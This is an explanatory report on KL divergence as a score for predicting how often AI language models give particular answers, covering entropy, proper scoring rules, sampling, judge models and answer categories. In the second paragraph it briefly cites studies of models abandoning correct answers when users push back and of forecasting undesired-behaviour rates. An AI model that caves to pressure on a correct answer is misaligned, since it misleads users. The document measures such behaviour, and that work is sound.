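# KL divergence as a score for predictions of AI model behaviour

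## What is being predicted and how a prediction is scored

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It comes from information theory and statistics, and researchers now also use it to score predictions about AI language models. A predictor states how likely a particular model, the *target model*, is to give each possible answer to a prompt. The evaluator then finds out how often the target model gives each answer and calculates the KL divergence between the predicted and actual distributions. A lower score is better, and zero means a perfect match. The predictor may be a person, a statistical formula, another language model, or the target model itself answering questions about its own behaviour.

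One purpose of such predictions is to test explanations. A good explanation of a model's past answers should help a predictor anticipate new ones, and *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) checks whether it does. Another purpose is to test how well a model can predict its own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) did this by asking language models how often they would, for instance, abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. Developers also want to forecast behaviour before release. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) compares OpenAI's advance estimates of how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would show 20 types of undesired behaviour with the rates found after launch.

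Of these, only Mills and colleagues use KL divergence as a score, along with two other measures. Blandfort and Pawar rely mainly on correlation, and OpenAI mostly looks at the factor by which an estimate was off. KL divergence would also work for their data, since a rate of 3% is a distribution over two outcomes, with probabilities of 3% and 97%.

### A yes/no example

Suppose an evaluator gives a target model a short story about an employee who has caught a friend padding an expense claim. The evaluator asks whether the employee should report it and accepts only yes or no. Over many runs of the same prompt, the target model answers yes 80% of the time. A predictor that has seen some of the model's answers to other questions, but none to this one, predicts a 60% probability of yes. The score measures how good that prediction is.

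The answers vary because a language model computes, at every step, a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and in ordinary use the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The predictor therefore has to predict a pair of numbers, 80% yes and 20% no, which form the *observed distribution*, P. The predictor's 60% and 40% form the *predicted distribution*, Q. The arithmetic is the same for five possible answers as for two.

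Checking only whether the predictor picked the target model's most likely answer would be simpler, but it would ignore how likely that answer is. The prediction here would get full marks, but so would predictions of 51%, 60%, 80% and 99%, which describe very different models. Target models that answer yes in 51% of runs and in 99% of runs would also both count as "yes" models, although a user of the 51% model would get a no almost half the time.

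This kind of marking is close to useless for rare behaviour. OpenAI puts the limit of its forecasting method at about one occurrence in 200,000 messages. At rates near that, the most likely outcome of nearly every conversation is that the behaviour doesn't occur, so a predictor that always answers "it won't happen" gets a nearly perfect mark without helping the developer.

### Surprisal and entropy

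A score that uses the whole distribution needs some way of charging a predictor for each answer that turns up. *Surprisal* does this. It is the negative logarithm of an answer's probability:

surprisal of x = −ln(probability of x)

An answer's surprisal is 0 at probability 1, 0.693 at probability 1/2, and 4.605 at probability 1/100. In the example, the predictor's distribution gives yes a surprisal of −ln 0.6 = 0.511 and no a surprisal of −ln 0.4 = 0.916. The target model's distribution gives 0.223 for yes and 1.609 for no.

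Surprisal uses a logarithm mainly so that surprisals add up. If the predictor gives yes 60% on each of two unrelated prompts, the probability of two yeses is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and −ln 0.36 is 1.022, twice the 0.511 for a single yes. Shannon (1948) defended the logarithm on similar grounds in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the paper that founded information theory, arguing that two punched cards should hold twice as much information as one. The base of the logarithm only sets the unit. Natural logarithms give *nats*, which are used throughout this report, and base 2 gives bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

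*Entropy* is the average surprisal of a distribution's answers under that same distribution. For the target model it is

H(P) = −Σ P(x) ln P(x)

where Σ means a sum over all the possible answers. In the example, H(P) = 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.500 nats. Entropy measures how unpredictable the target model is on this prompt. As Shannon pointed out, it is zero only when one outcome is certain, and it peaks when all outcomes are equally likely. For a yes/no question the peak is ln 2, or 0.693, at fifty-fifty.

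Shannon also showed that, apart from the choice of unit, this is the only formula that meets three requirements. It must change smoothly with the probabilities and grow with the number of equally likely outcomes. Splitting one choice into two successive ones, with the second weighted by how often it arises, must also leave the total unchanged. This last requirement is useful when evaluating language models, which sometimes refuse to answer. An evaluator can treat "refuse, yes or no" as a single three-way choice, or as a choice between refusing and answering followed by a choice between yes and no, and the entropy is the same either way. Shannon relied little on the theorem and thought the real justification for the definition lay in its consequences.

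### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

Entropy depends only on the target model's distribution over answers. *Cross-entropy* also depends on the prediction. It is an average that weights each answer by the target model's probability of giving it, but takes the answer's surprisal from the predicted distribution.

H(P, Q) = −Σ P(x) ln Q(x)

For the example this is 0.8 × 0.511 + 0.2 × 0.916 = 0.592 nats. It is higher than the entropy, and the excess is the *KL divergence*:

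D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

Calculating the KL divergence directly gives 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) = 0.2301 − 0.1386 = 0.0915, or about 0.092 nats. The term for "no" is negative because the predictor gave "no" a probability of 0.4, higher than its actual probability of 0.2. The total is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match.

To see that cross-entropy always equals entropy plus KL divergence, split the logarithm of the ratio into ln P(x) − ln Q(x). Then

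D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln P(x) − Σ P(x) ln Q(x) = −H(P) + H(P, Q)

and moving the entropy to the other side gives H(P, Q) = H(P) + D(P‖Q). In numbers, 0.592 = 0.500 + 0.092. Of the average surprisal that the predictor runs up, 0.500 comes from the target model's own randomness, and no predictor working from the prompt alone could avoid it. The remaining 0.092 is the predictor's error.

The split matters when an evaluator compares scores across prompts. On another prompt, where the target model is equally likely to produce either outcome, a prediction of exactly 50% is perfect and its KL divergence is zero. Yet its cross-entropy is 0.693, worse than the 0.592 of the flawed prediction in the example. If two predictors are scored on the same prompts, though, the entropy is the same for both, so cross-entropy and KL divergence rank them identically.

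Kullback and Leibler (1951) introduced KL divergence in *On information and sufficiency* while generalising Shannon's definition of information. Verdú (2024) recounts in *Relative information spectra with applications to statistical inference* that they saw a use for it in statistical inference, not in the data compression and transmission problems that Shannon had worked on.

On the statistical reading, an error of 0.092 nats is hard to detect from a handful of answers but very easy to detect from a hundred. Suppose the evaluator runs the prompt 100 times and gets 80 yeses and 20 noes. That result is about 9,400 times more probable if the true rate is 80% than if it is 60%. The factor is e raised to the power 100 × 0.0915. After ten runs with eight yeses, it is only about 2.5.

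It also helps to see how the score moves when the prediction changes and the target model stays at 80%:

| Predicted probability of yes | Most likely answer correct? | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | yes | 0.181 |
| 60% | yes | 0.092 |
| 70% | yes | 0.026 |
| 80% | yes | 0 |
| 99% | yes | 0.429 |

If a model gives one of two answers in 80% of runs, moving the prediction for that answer from 60% to 70% halves the error in percentage points and cuts the KL divergence by nearly three quarters, so small errors add very little to the KL divergence. The penalty also depends on the direction of the error. A prediction of 99% is 19 points too high and a prediction of 51% is 29 points too low, but the KL divergence is more than twice as large for 99%, because that prediction gives only a 1% probability to an answer that appears in a fifth of the runs.

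### Distances and scoring rules

KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense, although people often call it one. A distance is the same in both directions, but KL divergence changes when the distributions are swapped: in the example, D(Q‖P) is 0.105, while D(P‖Q) is 0.092. A distance also never gets shorter when measured through an intermediate point, but KL divergence can. The divergence from 80% to 50% is 0.193 nats, while the divergences from 80% to 65% and from 65% to 50% are 0.054 and 0.046, which add up to about half as much. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) describes divergences of this family as behaving like the square of a distance when the distributions are close together, which fits the pattern in the table.

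KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. This report always puts the observed distribution first, so the average is over the answers the target model actually gives. The notation may differ in the statistical literature. Waghmare and Ziegel write P for the forecast and Q for the truth, as do Gneiting and Raftery (2005) in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*.

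A more practical difficulty with distances is that computing one requires knowing both distributions. For a yes/no question, total variation distance is the difference between the two probabilities of yes. In the example it is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, which the evaluator can't compute without the 0.8. Weather forecasters never have such a number. A forecaster who gives a 60% chance of rain on Tuesday sees only whether it rains that day. Meteorologists therefore needed a way to grade a probability against a single event. A *scoring rule* does this by taking a predicted distribution and one outcome and returning a number.

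The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the answer that occurred. It is the scoring rule that corresponds to KL divergence, and it equals negative surprisal. The predictor in the example scores −0.511 if the target model answers yes on a given run and −0.916 if it answers no. The evaluator can compute these scores without knowing that the target model answers yes 80% of the time. Over many runs, the average score approaches 0.8 × (−0.511) + 0.2 × (−0.916) = −0.592, which is the negative of the cross-entropy.

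A scoring rule is *proper* if, on average, no prediction scores better than the true distribution. The log score is proper. Total variation distance is not proper when each single answer is treated as a distribution (100% yes, say) and a prediction is scored by its distance from that answer. Suppose the model answers yes 80% of the time. A prediction of 60% is 0.4 away from every yes and 0.6 away from every no, for an average distance of 0.44. The correct prediction, 80%, averages 0.32. A prediction of 100% averages 0.20 and so scores best, although it is wrong about the model.

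Waghmare and Ziegel treat a score as a penalty and define the divergence associated with a scoring rule as the prediction's average penalty minus the average penalty the true distribution would earn as a prediction. For the log score, this is KL divergence, here 0.592 − 0.500 = 0.092. An evaluator who has only single answers can therefore rank predictors by their average log scores, and one who also knows the target model's entropy can subtract it from a predictor's average to get the KL divergence.

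The sign of published log scores varies, because Gneiting and Raftery treat a score as a reward to maximise while Waghmare and Ziegel treat it as a penalty to minimise. The predictor in the example would get −0.592 under the first convention and 0.592 under the second.

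## How the observed and predicted distributions are obtained

The expense-claim example took as given the target model's 80% for yes and the predictor's 60%. In practice, an evaluator has to measure the 80% and get the 60% from the predictor. Evaluators can do each in several ways, which can give different numbers for the same model, so a published KL divergence is hard to interpret without knowing which methods were used.

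### Reading token probabilities

If the target model's weights are public, the evaluator can run the prompt once and read the probability of every possible next token. Suppose "Yes" has 52%, "yes" 20%, "No" 13% and "no" 5%, with the remaining 10% spread over tokens such as "It" and "I". The yes-like tokens add up to 72% and the no-like tokens to 18%. The evaluator then *renormalises* these two figures, dividing each by their total of 90%, to get 80% for yes and 20% for no.

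Renormalisation assumes that responses beginning with some other token would also split 80 to 20, which may be false. A response that begins with "It" could be "It would be wrong not to" or "It depends". If all the responses beginning with other tokens ended in yes, the true share of yes would be 82%, and if none did, it would be 72%. That range is narrow enough to accept here, but it would be too wide if the other tokens held most of the probability.

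Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, define the probability of an answer as the sum of the probabilities of all the complete strings that express it. Strings that express no valid answer go in a separate category. Nobody can list all these strings, so the first token's probability serves as an approximation.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, made the first token more informative by adding "My answer is" after the question. In some of their prompts, the model chose between two sentences labelled 1 and 2. They compared the probabilities of "1" and "2", then swapped the sentences and averaged the two results in case the model favoured a position. But with the added words, the probabilities measure how the model completes "My answer is", which may differ from how it responds to a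 user who typed only the question.

Token probabilities also depend on *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. At any other temperature T above 0, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. For example, if yes and no are the only possible tokens, at 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 94% and 6%. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token. Because the correct prediction depends on the temperature, the evaluator has to tell the predictor which one applies.

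### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer. The token "yes" at the end still has a probability, but only given the reasoning that precedes it in that particular run. The probability the evaluator wants is an average over every reasoning text r that the model might have written:

P(yes) = Σ P(r) × P(yes given r)

Suppose the reasoning favours reporting the friend in 80% of runs, and "yes" then has a probability of 99%. In the other 20%, the reasoning goes against reporting, and "yes" has a probability of 4%. The overall probability of "yes" is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.80, but an evaluator who reads the token probabilities in a single run will see either 99% or 4%. There are too many possible reasoning texts to average over them all, so the evaluator has to run the prompt repeatedly and count the answers. Switching the reasoning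 off would give a single set of probabilities, but not for the behaviour that most users of a reasoning model see.

Evaluators mostly can't get token probabilities from the leading commercial models, so they have to estimate the observed distribution by sampling. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists neither token probabilities nor custom temperatures as available for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and its November entry for GPT-6.2 doesn't mention them. For the rest of the GPT-6 family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove both settings from their requests unless reasoning is off, and reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which covers requests sent to Claude through OpenAI's software library, lists the field for token probabilities as always empty.

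Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* promoted logprobs as a view into the model's choices, but Google has since withdrawn them from the Gemini 3 series. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum that predates Gemini 4, J_Kvt asked whether their absence was a bug and was told it was intended.

| Models | Token probabilities | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
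| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | no | fixed |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | only with reasoning off | adjustable only with reasoning off |
| Claude 4.7 and later | no | fixed at 1 |
| Gemini 3 series | no | no effect on at least two models |

The two Gemini models are 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite. According to Schmalbach's blog post on Google's migration guide, a request that sets a temperature can still go through, but the setting has no effect. So an evaluator could easily report results "at temperature 0" that came from a different temperature.

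Partial access to token probabilities may not be enough either, because renormalisation needs the probabilities of the alternatives. In the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user found that GPT-5.2 returned the probability of the token it had produced but gave an error when asked for two or more alternatives. Researchers who rely on token probabilities therefore tend to use open models. For example, all 21 models that Song and colleagues used were open.

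### Counting repeated answers

Sampling works with any model that returns text. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) studied whether models can predict their own behaviour. In most of their tests, the target model ran at temperature 0 and gave one answer per prompt, so each prediction was either right or wrong. To test whole distributions, they ran each prompt 20 times at temperature 1. Twenty runs can only give frequencies in multiples of 5%, so an answer with a true probability of 3% will be measured as 0%, 5% or more. The section on limited samples covers how far such errors distort the KL divergence. Sampling can also be slow, because some interfaces, including the one Anthropic describes, return one answer per request.

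Sampling and token probabilities can also give different results for rare answers. Anthropic fixes top_p at 0.99 on recent Claude models, so at each step the software draws only from the most likely tokens that together make up 99% of the probability. Tokens in the last 1% never appear, even though the model gives them some probability. Sampled frequencies are the better target for predicting what users will see.

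### Sorting free text with a judge model

Most responses are longer than one word and two are rarely identical, so the evaluator has to sort them into categories to get a distribution. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models and found no agreement on what makes two outputs similar. One researcher had asked a model for stories about a boy and his pet. The plots differed, but the boy was always named Joe and the dog was always named Fido. These stories would fall into many categories if sorted by plot, but only one if sorted by the boy's name.

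Once the categories exist, a second language model, the *judge*, usually reads each response and labels it, since people are too slow to label thousands of responses. The judge's mistakes can bias the measured distribution, and collecting more responses doesn't remove that bias. Suppose the target model recommends reporting the friend in 80% of its responses, and the judge misses 10% of those recommendations and wrongly finds one in 5% of the other responses. The measured rate is then 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73, so a prediction of 80%, which is exactly right about the model, gets a KL divergence of 0.014 nats instead of zero.

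If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, perhaps from a few hundred responses that people have labelled, it is easy to undo the damage:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − miss rate)

In this example, the corrected rate is (0.73 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.80. The correction is much less useful for rare behaviour. If a behaviour has a true rate of 0.1%, and the judge misses 10% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, the measured rate is about 1.1%. That is about eleven times the true rate, and nearly all of the flagged responses are false alarms. Correcting the measured rate requires a very precise estimate of the false-positive rate. An evaluator who estimated it at 1.1% instead of 1% would calculate a true rate below zero.

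If the predictor learns from examples labelled by the same judge, it may also learn the judge's errors. It may then predict 73%, which matches the judge's labels but not the model's actual behaviour, and get a perfect score. Checking some of the test responses by hand would expose this.

Responses that fit none of the intended categories need their own category. For a coin toss, Wagner and Abend use heads, tails and invalid. For the expense-claim question, the leftover responses would include "it depends" and refusals. Some refusals don't arrive as ordinary text. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, when Fable 5.1's safety classifiers decline a request, the reply carries a special "refusal" code, and developers can have another model answer instead. An evaluator who leaves this fallback on will count some of the other model's answers as the target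 model's.

### Getting the prediction

Even when the target model predicts its own behaviour, the evaluator has to measure that behaviour, because the model's description of it is also a prediction. For pairs of sentences, Song and colleagues compared the one a model gave the higher probability with the one it picked when asked about grammar. The choices agreed only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

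The most direct way to get a prediction from a person or a language model is to ask for percentages, but the numbers may be too coarse. A predictor that rounds to the nearest 10% will turn 3% into 0%, and KL divergence is infinite if an answer predicted at 0% occurs. The percentages may also fail to add up to 100, since, as Wagner and Abend point out, nothing in this method forces them to. Suppose the observed answers are 80% yes and 20% no, and a predictor gives 80% to each. The formula returns 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.8) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.8) = −0.277, which is lower than the 0 that a perfect prediction would get. The evaluator should first rescale the prediction to 50% and 50%, which gives 0.193 nats. For a yes/no question, asking only for the probability of yes avoids the problem.

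When the predictor is a language model with accessible token probabilities, the evaluator can ask it which answer the target model will give and read the probabilities of "yes" and "no". These sum to one after renormalisation and are not limited to round numbers. But their meaning depends on how the predictor treats the question, which Wagner and Abend illustrate with a biased coin. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, guessing heads every time is right most often, so a predictor trained to give correct answers should put all its probability on heads. In the expense-claim example, a predictor could correctly estimate that the target model says yes 80% of the time and still put 99% on "yes", which gives a KL divergence of 0.429 nats.

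If only text is available, the evaluator can ask for a single guess many times and count the guesses. Here too, the guesses can pile up on the most likely answer, and a low temperature makes this worse. At temperature 0 every guess is the same, so the predicted distribution always gives one answer 100%. At temperature 1 the results can be better than the coin argument suggests. Binder and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict features of its own answers, using only its most likely answer to each prompt. In a test where the model continued a list of animals, the mean absolute deviation between the frequencies of its guesses and those of its actual answers fell from 23.0 before training to 8.7 after it, although the training data did not show how often the less likely answers occurred. A different model trained on the same kind of data only reached 21.3. An evaluator should therefore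 check that the guesses carry information about the distribution before treating their frequencies as probabilities.

A fitted statistical model avoids most of these problems. The evaluator might fit a logistic regression, a standard formula for turning measured features into a probability, to the target model's answers to earlier prompts. Its probabilities sum to one, and it is usually fitted by minimising cross-entropy, which also minimises KL divergence on the same data. But new prompts may differ from those in the data, and if some feature perfectly separates the past yeses from the noes, fitting without regularisation pushes the predictions towards 0% and 100%. The data must also come from the same setting as the behaviour being predicted. A regression fitted to answers at temperature 0 learns which answer is most likely, and will be overconfident about behaviour at temperature 1.

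### How the choice of categories changes the score

Even with both distributions in hand, the score depends on which answers the evaluator counts as the same. Binder and colleagues give the example of a model that, asked to name an animal, says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If the question is only what the second letter will be, "cat" and "bat" merge into a 70% chance of "a". Now suppose a predictor gives cat 40%, bear 40% and bat 20%. Its KL divergence depends on the grouping:

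| Answers merged | Observed (%) | Predicted (%) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 60, 30, 10 | 40, 40, 20 | 0.088 |
| bear and bat | 60, 40 | 40, 60 | 0.081 |
| cat and bear | 90, 10 | 80, 20 | 0.037 |
| cat and bat | 70, 30 | 60, 40 | 0.022 |
| all three | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Merging never raises the KL divergence, because the full score is the sum of two parts: the KL divergence between the merged distributions, and the KL divergence within each merged group, weighted by how often the target model's answer falls in that group. When "cat" and "bat" merge, the first part is 0.022. Within the group, the target model answers "cat" six times out of seven, while the prediction implies four times out of six, a divergence of 0.094. The full score is therefore 0.022 + 0.7 × 0.094 = 0.088. Merging drops the second part, which is never negative and is zero only if the predicted proportions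 within the group match the target model's.

This is a case of the *data-processing inequality*, under which applying the same operation to both distributions cannot increase the KL divergence between them. The inequality does not cover judge errors, because the judge relabels only the target model's answers, which is how a correct prediction of 80% could score 0.014.

An evaluator can therefore make every predictor look better by using fewer categories. Merging categories can also change which predictor wins. Suppose a rival gives cat 30%, bear 30% and bat 40%. On the three animals it scores 0.277, much worse than the first predictor's 0.088. On the second letter it scores a perfect 0, while the first predictor scores 0.022. Both rankings are correct, but one compares predictions of the animal and the other compares predictions of the second letter. The evaluator should therefore choose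 the categories before seeing the predictions, and keep answers separate if the difference between them matters in practice.

Leaving a category out is riskier than merging it, because it can move the score in either direction. Suppose the target model answers yes to a prompt 40% of the time, answers no 10% of the time and refuses 50% of the time. One predictor gives 30%, 20% and 50%, and scores 0.046 nats. If the evaluator discards the refusals and rescales, the observed share of yes answers becomes 80%, the predicted share becomes 60%, and the score doubles to 0.092. Another predictor gives 76%, 19% and 5%. It badly underestimates the refusals and scores 0.830, but discarding them lowers its score to zero. Renormalising over yes-like and no-like tokens discards answers in the same way, so an evaluator who does it should also report the total probability of the other tokens.

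## Why KL divergence is used: its link to the log score

Many formulas can measure the gap between an observed and a predicted distribution over the same answers. The main argument for KL divergence is that it differs from the log score only by a term that no predictor can influence. It therefore shares the log score's most useful property, that predictors can expect to do best by reporting what they believe.

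### From the log score to KL divergence

Cross-entropy, as the first section showed, is the target model's entropy plus the KL divergence. Restated in log scores, this compares an ideal predictor, which knows the target model's distribution P and reports it, with an actual predictor that reports Q:

Σ P(x) ln P(x) − Σ P(x) ln Q(x) = D(P‖Q)

The first sum is the ideal predictor's expected log score and the second is the actual predictor's, so the KL divergence is how much expected log score the actual predictor loses through its errors.

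The ideal predictor's expected score is minus the entropy of P. Mills and colleagues describe their KL metric as the log score "normalized by the entropy" of the model's distribution, with the sign reversed. The entropy should be subtracted, although "normalized" often means "divided", and the choice can change which predictor scores better. Suppose a test has two prompts, and the target model answers yes 80% of the time on the first and 99% on the second. Predictor A predicts 60% and 99%, while predictor B predicts 80% and 95%.

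| Average over the two prompts | Predictor A | Predictor B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score (higher is better) | −0.324 | −0.291 | B |
| KL divergence: entropy subtracted | 0.046 | 0.012 | B |
| Cross-entropy divided by entropy | 1.09 | 1.22 | A |

Subtraction takes the same amount from both predictors' scores on each prompt, so the gap between them stays at 0.033 and the ranking can't change. Division magnifies errors on prompts where the target model is nearly deterministic, which reverses the ranking here. It is also undefined if the target model always gives the same answer, because the entropy is then zero.

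The equivalence also holds when P is a set of measured frequencies. Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, note that the average score and the corresponding divergence rank competitors in the same order. They suggest that the divergence may be preferable because it is never negative and equals zero for a perfect match.

That fixed zero partly helps when comparing predictors tested on different prompts. Gneiting and Raftery warn that weather is easier to predict in some places and seasons than in others, so a forecaster with a better score may simply have had an easier task. Subtracting the entropy removes the difficulty caused by the target model's randomness. A prompt can also be difficult because it is unlike anything the predictor has seen, and KL divergence doesn't correct for that.

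### Why the true distribution scores best

The log score is strictly proper because KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when Q equals P. This fact is known as *Gibbs' inequality*. Its proof needs only one property of the logarithm: ln t is at most t − 1 for every positive t, and the two are equal only at t = 1. Setting t = Q(x)/P(x) gives

−D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( Q(x) / P(x) ) ≤ Σ P(x) ( Q(x)/P(x) − 1 ) = Σ Q(x) − Σ P(x) ≤ 0

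The sums cover the answers that the target model sometimes gives. Over those answers, P adds up to 1 and Q adds up to at most 1, so the last expression can't be positive. The predictor in the previous section could get a negative score because it gave 80% to yes and 80% to no. Those probabilities add up to 1.6, so the last step of the proof fails.

Gneiting and Raftery trace the log score back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed it in 1952. It is one of many proper scores. Savage described the whole family in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery later gave a rigorous version of his result.

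The ideal predictor's expected log score, plotted against the true probability of yes, is a curve that starts at 0, falls to −0.693 at a probability of one half, and rises back to 0. The straight line that touches this curve at 60% gives the expected score of a forecast of 60% at any true probability. At a true probability of 80%, the curve is at −0.500 and the line is at −0.592. The vertical gap between them, 0.092, is the KL divergence.

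A curve that bends upwards never lies below a line that touches it, so no prediction can score better on average than the true probability. Any other curve of this kind produces another proper score. A parabola, for example, produces the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities, which is the basis of the Brier score. If the curve is smooth, mathematicians call the gap between the curve and the line a *Bregman divergence*.

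Propriety therefore rules out some scores, but it leaves many besides KL divergence. Mills and colleagues give propriety as their reason for using KL divergence in ALMANACS, but it is an equally good reason to use the squared difference.

### When the predictor is unsure

A predictor rarely knows the target model's distribution and may be considering several possibilities. Suppose a developer has tried to train a behaviour out of a model. The predictor is 90% confident that the training worked and the behaviour rate on a certain prompt is 0. It gives a 10% probability that the training failed and the rate is 0.5. Should the predictor answer 0, which is probably right, or 0.05, the average of the two rates weighted by their probabilities?

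Under KL divergence, the answer is 0.05. To see why, let the predictor give probability w_k to the possibility that the target model's distribution is P_k. Its expected KL divergence is

Σ w_k D(P_k‖Q) = −Σ w_k H(P_k) − Σ M(x) ln Q(x)

where M(x) = Σ w_k P_k(x) is the mean of the possible distributions. The first term doesn't depend on the prediction. The second is the cross-entropy between M and Q, and by Gibbs' inequality it is lowest when Q equals M. So the predictor should report the mean of its beliefs.

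Scoring by absolute difference leads to a different report. Raising the prediction from 0 to 0.01 brings it 0.01 closer to the true rate if the training failed, which has a probability of 10%, and moves it 0.01 further away otherwise, so the expected error increases. In general, raising the prediction reduces the expected error only while the true rate is more likely to lie above it than below it. The best report is therefore the median of the predictor's beliefs, which is 0 here.

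| Predicted rate | Expected KL divergence (nats) | Expected absolute difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.050 |
| 0.01 | 0.170 | 0.058 |
| 0.05 | 0.129 | 0.090 |
| 0.10 | 0.146 | 0.130 |

The difference matters when a developer adds up predictions. If the beliefs are accurate, about 100 out of 1,000 prompts of this kind will have a rate of 0.5, so running all 1,000 once will produce the behaviour about 50 times. Predictions of 0.05 add up to 50, while predictions of 0 would lead the developer to expect no cases at all.

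Under KL divergence and some other scores, a predictor's expected score is best when it reports the mean. According to *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009), a score has this property if and only if it belongs to the Bregman family, which includes the squared difference. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) credits Savage with proving that only this family has it. For the median, *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) gives a separate class of piecewise linear scores that includes the absolute difference. An evaluator who wants a typical rate could reasonably ask for the median, but *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* stresses that the predictor needs to know in advance which of the two to report.

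Even a predictor that knows the true rate can face this problem if the evaluator measures the rate from a few runs. Suppose the true rate is 10% and the evaluator runs the prompt five times. The behaviour has a 59% chance of never appearing, so the median measured rate is 0. A prediction of 0 has an expected absolute difference of 0.100 from the measured rate, compared with 0.118 for the correct prediction of 10%. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues call a divergence *k-proper* if the true distribution gets the best expected result when the evaluator has k observations. They prove that KL divergence is k-proper for every k. The Hellinger distance, which other climate researchers had proposed for comparing models with data, generally is not, although the problem disappears as k grows.

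### What the number means in coding and betting

A KL divergence of 0.092 nats also measures the extra space needed to store a target model's answers using a code based on the prediction. Compact storage gives shorter codes to more common answers, and the ideal code length for an answer is its surprisal (Painsky and Wornell, 2018, *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*). For 1,000 answers to the expense-claim prompt, a code that fits the true distribution needs about 722 bits, while one that fits the 60% prediction needs about 854. The extra 132 bits are 1,000 times the KL divergence, converted from nats to bits.

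McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, describes surprisal as the information a forecaster still has to learn from the outcome. On this view, a good forecaster has little left to learn. A forecaster who gave rain a probability of 25% learns 2 bits if it rains and about 0.4 bits if it stays dry.

The betting interpretation treats the predictor as a bookmaker whose odds match its probabilities. In the example, a winning $1 stake returns $1.67 on yes (1/0.6) and $2.50 on no (1/0.4). Before each run, a gambler who knows the true distribution puts 80% of her money on yes and 20% on no. A yes multiplies her money by 0.8/0.6 = 1.33, and a no multiplies it by 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The average logarithm of these multipliers is the KL divergence. After 80 yeses and 20 noes, she has about 9,400 times her starting money. This factor equals the strength of the evidence against the 60% prediction,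 calculated earlier, because both calculations multiply P(x)/Q(x) over all the answers.

Gibbs' inequality shows that no other fixed way of splitting the gambler's money would make it grow faster in the long run. But this assumes that she reinvests everything and cares about growth. A gambler who wanted the highest expected winnings would put all her money on yes every time and lose everything at the first no. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) ties the log score to a bettor whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of her wealth. The argument is weaker for evaluators whose gains and losses don't compound.

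Gneiting and Raftery describe another way to connect scores to decisions. Suppose a developer will hold back a model if the probability of some behaviour exceeds a threshold. Different developers have different thresholds. A proper score for yes/no questions amounts to a weighted average of the losses across all thresholds. The squared difference weights every threshold equally. The log score gives a threshold q the weight 1/(q(1 − q)), which is about 25 times as large at 1% as at 50%. This makes the log score a natural choice if even a small probability of the behaviour would change the developer's decision.

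### Combining prompts and merging answers

Surprisals add up over unrelated prompts, and so do log scores and KL divergences. Suppose the target model answers yes 80% of the time on each of two unrelated prompts, and the predictor says 60% for each. The KL divergence is 0.0915 for each prompt, which adds up to 0.183. Scoring the four possible pairs of answers as one distribution also gives 0.183. The sum of squared differences, by contrast, is 0.160 when the prompts are scored separately and 0.106 when they are scored as pairs. An evaluator using KL divergence therefore gets the same total whether they treat 20 unrelated yes/no prompts as 20 items or as one item with about a million possible answer patterns.

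The log score is also convenient for longer text. A language model's probability for a whole response is the product of its probabilities for each token given the tokens before it, so the log score for the response is the sum of the log scores for its tokens, even though the tokens are not independent.

*A Unified Treatment of Predictive Model Comparison* (2015) singles out KL divergence from the *f-divergences*, a family of measures that depend on the ratios between the two distributions' probabilities. It argues that only KL divergence is additive across independent parts.

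A related argument for KL divergence is that merging answers never raises it, as the previous section showed, but can raise the sum of squared differences. In the animal example, the target model said cat, bear and bat 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and the prediction was 40%, 40% and 20%. The squared differences add up to 0.06. When the evaluator merges bear and bat, the sum rises to 0.08, so the prediction looks worse even though the evaluator is asking for less detail.

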